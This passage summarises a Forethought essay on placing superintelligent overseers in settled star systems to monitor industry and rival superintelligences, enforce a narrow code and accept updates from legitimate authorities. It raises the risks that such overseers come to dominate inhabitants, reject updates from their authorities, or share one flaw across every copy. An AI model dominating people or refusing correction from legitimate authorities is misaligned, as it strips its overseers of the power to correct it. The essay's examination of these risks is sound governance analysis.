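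The argument for an overseer starts from the problem that punishment by distant civilisations would come too late, even if they were willing to get involved. Strong defences could protect most nodes from conquest, but Forethought lists other dangers a single rogue star system could create. It could waste resources in a race for territory, or cause enormous suffering behind defences that nobody could break. In the worst case, it might destroy everything within reach. One speculative example is vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Nobody knows whether triggering it is physically possible, but if someone triggered it, nobody could punish them afterwards.

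The overseer would therefore act before a violation. It would be more powerful than anything else in its star system, and would monitor industrial growth and the creation of other superintelligences to keep that advantage. It would require every departing probe to carry a copy of the overseer, and it would enforce limits on racing. Within those rules, the inhabitants could govern themselves as they liked.

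It might also make it easier for distant nodes to cooperate. Two traders could ask the overseers at both ends to check and enforce their contract, so that a cheater would face a penalty immediately instead of after a round trip of millions of years. How far apart traders could be and still keep their promises would then no longer depend on their patience. The overseers might also collect taxes for shared projects, such as research or defence against aliens.

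This moves the problem of drift from the colonists to the overseer. A short list of prohibitions should be easier to preserve than a whole set of values, and the proposal relies on backups, error correction and software with mathematically verified behaviour to preserve it. But the overseer would still have to interpret terms such as "property rights" and "astronomical suffering" in societies its designers never imagined, and proving that its software meets a specification does not show that the specification matches what people wanted.

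Forethought acknowledges that the plan would be a form of lock-in. A code that was too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress, but rogue actors could get around one that was too narrow or rewrite one that was too easy to change. The essay suggests delaying expansion until people have reflected on the code and technology is nearly mature, and having overseers accept updates from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote by everyone. In a fully settled Galaxy, collecting votes at the centre and sending out the result would take about 100,000 years. Until an update arrived, overseers would have to deal with any new danger under the old rules.

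The power to decide which updates are legitimate could matter more than the original code. If one faction gained that power, it would command a force that no star system could resist. The overseers would keep the lineage orderly, but they could come to dominate the inhabitants, who would obey whether or not they still accepted the rules. It is also hard to design overseers that reject harmful updates but accept good ones, because an overseer that could reject an order from the authorities would itself be an authority.

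If the same overseer design were used everywhere, one flaw could affect every overseer. Using different designs would reduce that risk but make it more likely that at least one is flawed. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. With a single design, there is a 1% chance that every overseer is flawed. With ten independent designs, it is almost impossible that all are flawed, but there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one is. Ten designs would be safer if the main danger were the overseers themselves, but a single design would be safer if one unguarded star system could destroy everything.

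The surveillance would have to be extensive, perhaps covering every large industrial site, and some people would see this as a loss of freedom even if the overseer never intervened. Forethought proposes that the overseers could switch themselves off once all reachable stars were settled and the galaxies had drifted out of contact. A disaster in one galaxy could then not spread to the others, though nothing would prevent a cruel society from causing suffering within its own galaxy. The essay says no present government should have such power, and that its authors would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that an overseer would enforce only the narrow code.
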